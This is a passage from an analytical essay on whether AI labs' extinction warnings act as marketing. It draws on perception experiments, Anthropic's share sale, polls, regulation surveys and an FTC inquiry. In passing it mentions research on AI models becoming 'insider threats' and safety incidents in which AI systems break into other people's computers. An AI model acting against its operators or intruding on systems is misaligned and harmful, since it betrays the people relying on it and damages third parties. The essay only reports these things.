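One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The correction matters because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four of those would look true by luck even if all were false. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

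This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which a reader who worries about extinction stops caring about biased software. It is weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril's argument about politicians, because survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, while a parliamentary committee has limited time and must choose which one to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants also read only five headlines, and several years of such headlines might affect them differently.

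### Does danger make AI look better?

If Serazio is right that danger makes AI sound powerful, a doom warning should make people expect more from the product. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, though the effect was weaker in the third experiment. So a warning may make AI seem more powerful in general, but customers don't pay for the power to do harm. The second experiment also asked people how powerful they thought AI was, but the article's main text doesn't give their answers.

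Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked more directly about AI's usefulness. They gave 97 Americans seven or eight pages of alarming reading from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's research on how AI models could become "insider threats".

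After the reading, participants' view of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. They didn't come to expect more from AI as a worker. Beforehand, 35% of those with an opinion thought that within 10 to 20 years AI would manage medical treatment at least as well as human doctors. Afterwards 31% did, a change too small to mean much. The average on a combined measure of whether AI could take over from people didn't change.

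This counts against Serazio's theory, but the sample was only 97 people, and the researchers tested only whether those people changed their minds. The other 718 participants, who read neutral explanations of AI and answered the same questions, are a rough comparison group. Their confidence in safety testing rose by 0.13 to 0.27, which makes the fall among the alarmed readers more striking.

Agreement that people might lose control of AI fell even among those who had just read about catastrophe, but by only 0.14, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups. The second questionnaire contained more extreme statements than the first, such as that people might be unable to turn AI off, so everyone probably found them harder to accept. The alarming texts may well have increased fear of losing control, which would explain the smaller drop among those who read them.

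The result about testing is awkward for Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful lab. Its research was part of a packet of three texts that made readers trust safety tests less, though we can't tell which text had that effect.

A German study comes closest to testing customers. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) asked 862 people to read a news article about a chatbot that had given patients better answers than doctors did. One version stressed progress and another stressed risk. When the article described the chatbot in neutral language, people who read about progress trusted the AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly keener to use it, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap in trust disappeared when the article used machine-like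 terms such as precision and objectivity.

In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages and then talked to a chatbot about a different subject. The article's slant did not directly affect their trust in the chatbot or their intention to use such systems, perhaps because they relied on their experience of the chatbot instead. Articles about risk did make people slightly more afraid, and those who were more afraid were slightly less keen to use AI.

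Good news also seems to sell AI better than bad news when the subject is the environment. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects made people more interested in AI-enabled appliances and less supportive of regulation.

Danger didn't make people keener to use or buy AI in any of these experiments. But none of them combined an extinction warning with a real purchase, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests such a warning on investors or on companies that buy AI. The claim that fear sells is therefore still a guess about these groups, whose money matters most to the labs. A researcher could easily test it on investors by giving fund managers two versions of Anthropic's prospectus, one with the sentence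 about existential risk and one without, and asking what they would pay for a share.

### Share prices

Share prices show what investors did with their money, but not why. In early February 2026, investors sold shares in software and data companies after Anthropic released tools that could do legal and other office work. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16% in a day. On 23 February, IBM fell about 13% after Anthropic said that Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that still brings IBM a lot of business. At the same time, investors were worried about new tariffs, and a scenario by the research firm Citrini, written as a history of mass unemployment in 2028, was spreading.

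Companies soon began treating viral posts about AI as a financial risk. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) advised companies to explain their place in the AI era before "an external voice or viral X thread does".

The February falls in software shares are the best market evidence for Olson's claim. People who sold because of AI must have thought it was powerful, and Anthropic raised $30 billion that month. But the sellers were reacting to new products and a story about jobs. Someone who feared human extinction would have little reason to sell shares in a legal publisher, since extinction would make the cash as useless to them as the shares.

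Doom warnings had no such obvious effect. Jacob Coxon's thread drew a huge audience in September, yet the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record in October. It fell 5.5% on 5 November, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares in September, so there was no direct way to measure how the warnings affected their value.

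Anthropic's share sale came two weeks after that fall. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. The price rose 17% on the first day, to about $97, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the $83 sale price within a week, but by 4 December were trading at around $120, about 45% above it.

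Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk in October, and the company broke the record for a share sale in November. This doesn't show that the warning helped sell the shares, because we don't know how the same sale would have gone without it. Investors might have paid only $70 a share for a company that never mentioned extinction, or they might have paid $95.

The warning and the sale may also have had a common cause. Swoboda and colleagues suspect that one cause lay behind both the worry and the investment that followed ChatGPT. Better models could similarly have led to both Anthropic's warnings and its sales in 2026, because a model that finds flaws in old software attracts customers and frightens some of its own developers. Warnings and investment would then rise together even if no investor had heard a warning.

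The price since the sale suggests that investors were reacting to things other than extinction warnings. It fell by more than 14% from its first close and then rose by more than 45%, all in about two weeks, while Anthropic's official position on extinction hardly changed. Anthropic's quarrel with rivals over who should control superintelligent AI began during that time, but there was also a lot of other news about AI companies.

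Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists could run an event study. They would take the change in its share price on the day of each warning, subtract the change in similar companies' shares, and average the results. If, for illustration, the price typically moves by 5% a day for unrelated reasons, chance alone would typically shift the average over four warnings by about 2.5%. Researchers would need about 100 warnings to clearly distinguish a 1% effect from chance. Even then, the result would be misleading if executives tended to issue warnings on days when the company also had good news.

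### Voters

Americans mostly distrust AI, which would be surprising if the warnings were a successful marketing campaign. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys that November, and in each one more Americans were negative than positive about AI. It also cited a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Serazio calls the technology "deeply unpopular", linking to a June survey by the Pew Research Center.

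However, Just Capital (2026) found in June that public confidence in AI's benefits for business and the economy was growing. The polls don't really conflict, because people can expect AI to make companies richer and still resent it.

Doom warnings probably caused only part of the hostility. In October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned, 48.6% of Americans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, according to a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026). People were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

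Still, warnings can change people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% among 89 people who attended the Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. People who attend such an event aren't typical voters, but the difference suggests that warnings work best on people who are new to them.

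Warnings can also make people want more regulation. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans, one group read a mock news article on AI's dangers and another read only a definition of AI. The first group supported AI's development less, by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and favoured federal regulation slightly more, by 0.21. An equally long article on AI's benefits raised support for development by only 0.24 and didn't change views on regulation. The article on dangers was mostly about subjects such as jobs, schools and surveillance, so a doom warning might have a different effect.

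Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. People chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first, and the preference was strongest among those who thought AI was risky. If warnings make people see more risk, they may also increase demand for rules that would be expensive for the labs. But the link between seeing risk and preferring safety-first rules is only a correlation, and people who like strict rules may be more inclined to see risk.

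People who want regulation won't necessarily do anything to get it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They repeatedly showed each person four messages and asked which were most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. The method only compares messages with one another, so warnings of extinction might still move some people to act. The ranking can also explain why 73% of people tell a pollster they are concerned about human survival but few of them campaign about it.

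The researchers work for advocacy and communications groups and take extinction seriously themselves, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children because this would create public demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. This openly planned messaging gives some support to the safety-campaign version, although the plan is to talk less about extinction. Campaigners who wanted only to win regulation would have good reason to follow the advice, so those who keep warning of extinction probably do so because they believe it.

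### Is public hostility a cost?

If the warnings are marketing, it is hard to see why companies would keep giving them to a hostile public. That hostility can do the labs serious harm, since local opposition has already blocked or delayed dozens of data-centre projects.

One explanation is that the warnings are meant for a different audience. Fortune (2026) suggests that Amodei's warnings worked on engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, who took them as a sign of diligence, but may have backfired with the wider public. The article compares this with the airline industry, which learned that mentioning a fear about your own product can be worse than saying nothing. The explanation is plausible, and it would account for how the same sentence could reassure a bank's technology department and frighten a voter. But a company that understood this would presumably warn investors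 in private and try to keep everyone else calm, whereas Amodei published his September essay publicly and then went on CNN.

A company might also accept the hostility because its competitors bear most of the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning costs the industry $10 billion in delays and new rules, and the lab that issued it bears $1 billion of that. The lab gains overall if the warning brings it more than $1 billion in sales or investment, while the rest of the industry loses $9 billion. This would help explain why rivals complain about Anthropic's "fear-based marketing". The explanation is weaker for the most extreme warnings, because a ban on advanced AI would hurt Anthropic more than Google or Microsoft, which have other businesses.

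The public's hostility counts against the marketing theory but doesn't refute it, because companies can misjudge their audience and most of the public's complaints are about things other than extinction. It counts more strongly against the claim that the labs planned the whole effect, since they would have to have planned the backlash too. Someone who sincerely believed the warning would face the same backlash and might decide that giving it was still worthwhile.

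### Regulators

In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

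The September warnings can't have caused an inquiry that began in the summer. Earlier warnings might have contributed, but the safety incidents are a more likely cause, since the FTC asked about them. A consumer protection agency would have reason to investigate AI systems that break into other people's computers even if nobody had warned of extinction.

The warnings could still make the companies' legal position worse. The FTC is using its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Roughly, a company deceives its customers if it says something likely to mislead a reasonable person about a matter that affects their decision. Anthropic has praised its own safeguards, while Evan Hubinger, who works there, has admitted that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Both statements can be true, because the first is about today's products and the second about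 future ones. But a lawyer arguing that Anthropic had oversold its safety could quote Hubinger.

In principle, a company could also deceive people by exaggerating a danger to sell them protection. Such deception would be much harder to prove in a warning about extinction than in a claim about a specific product, because nobody can show that a forecast about superintelligence is false until the predicted time has passed.

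The inquiry fits badly with both the theory that fear keeps regulators away and David Sacks's theory that Anthropic uses fear to capture them. The regulator still intervened, using powers it already had to ask questions the companies would probably rather not answer. The subpoenas don't show that nobody tried either strategy, since either may have failed here or worked elsewhere.

The FTC's inquiry might eventually produce better evidence of intent than any poll or share price could. The agency asked about safety rather than marketing, but a search for safety documents may also turn up messages about marketing. The FTC generally keeps such documents confidential while it investigates. If it sues, some could become public in court, as the cigarette companies' memos did.
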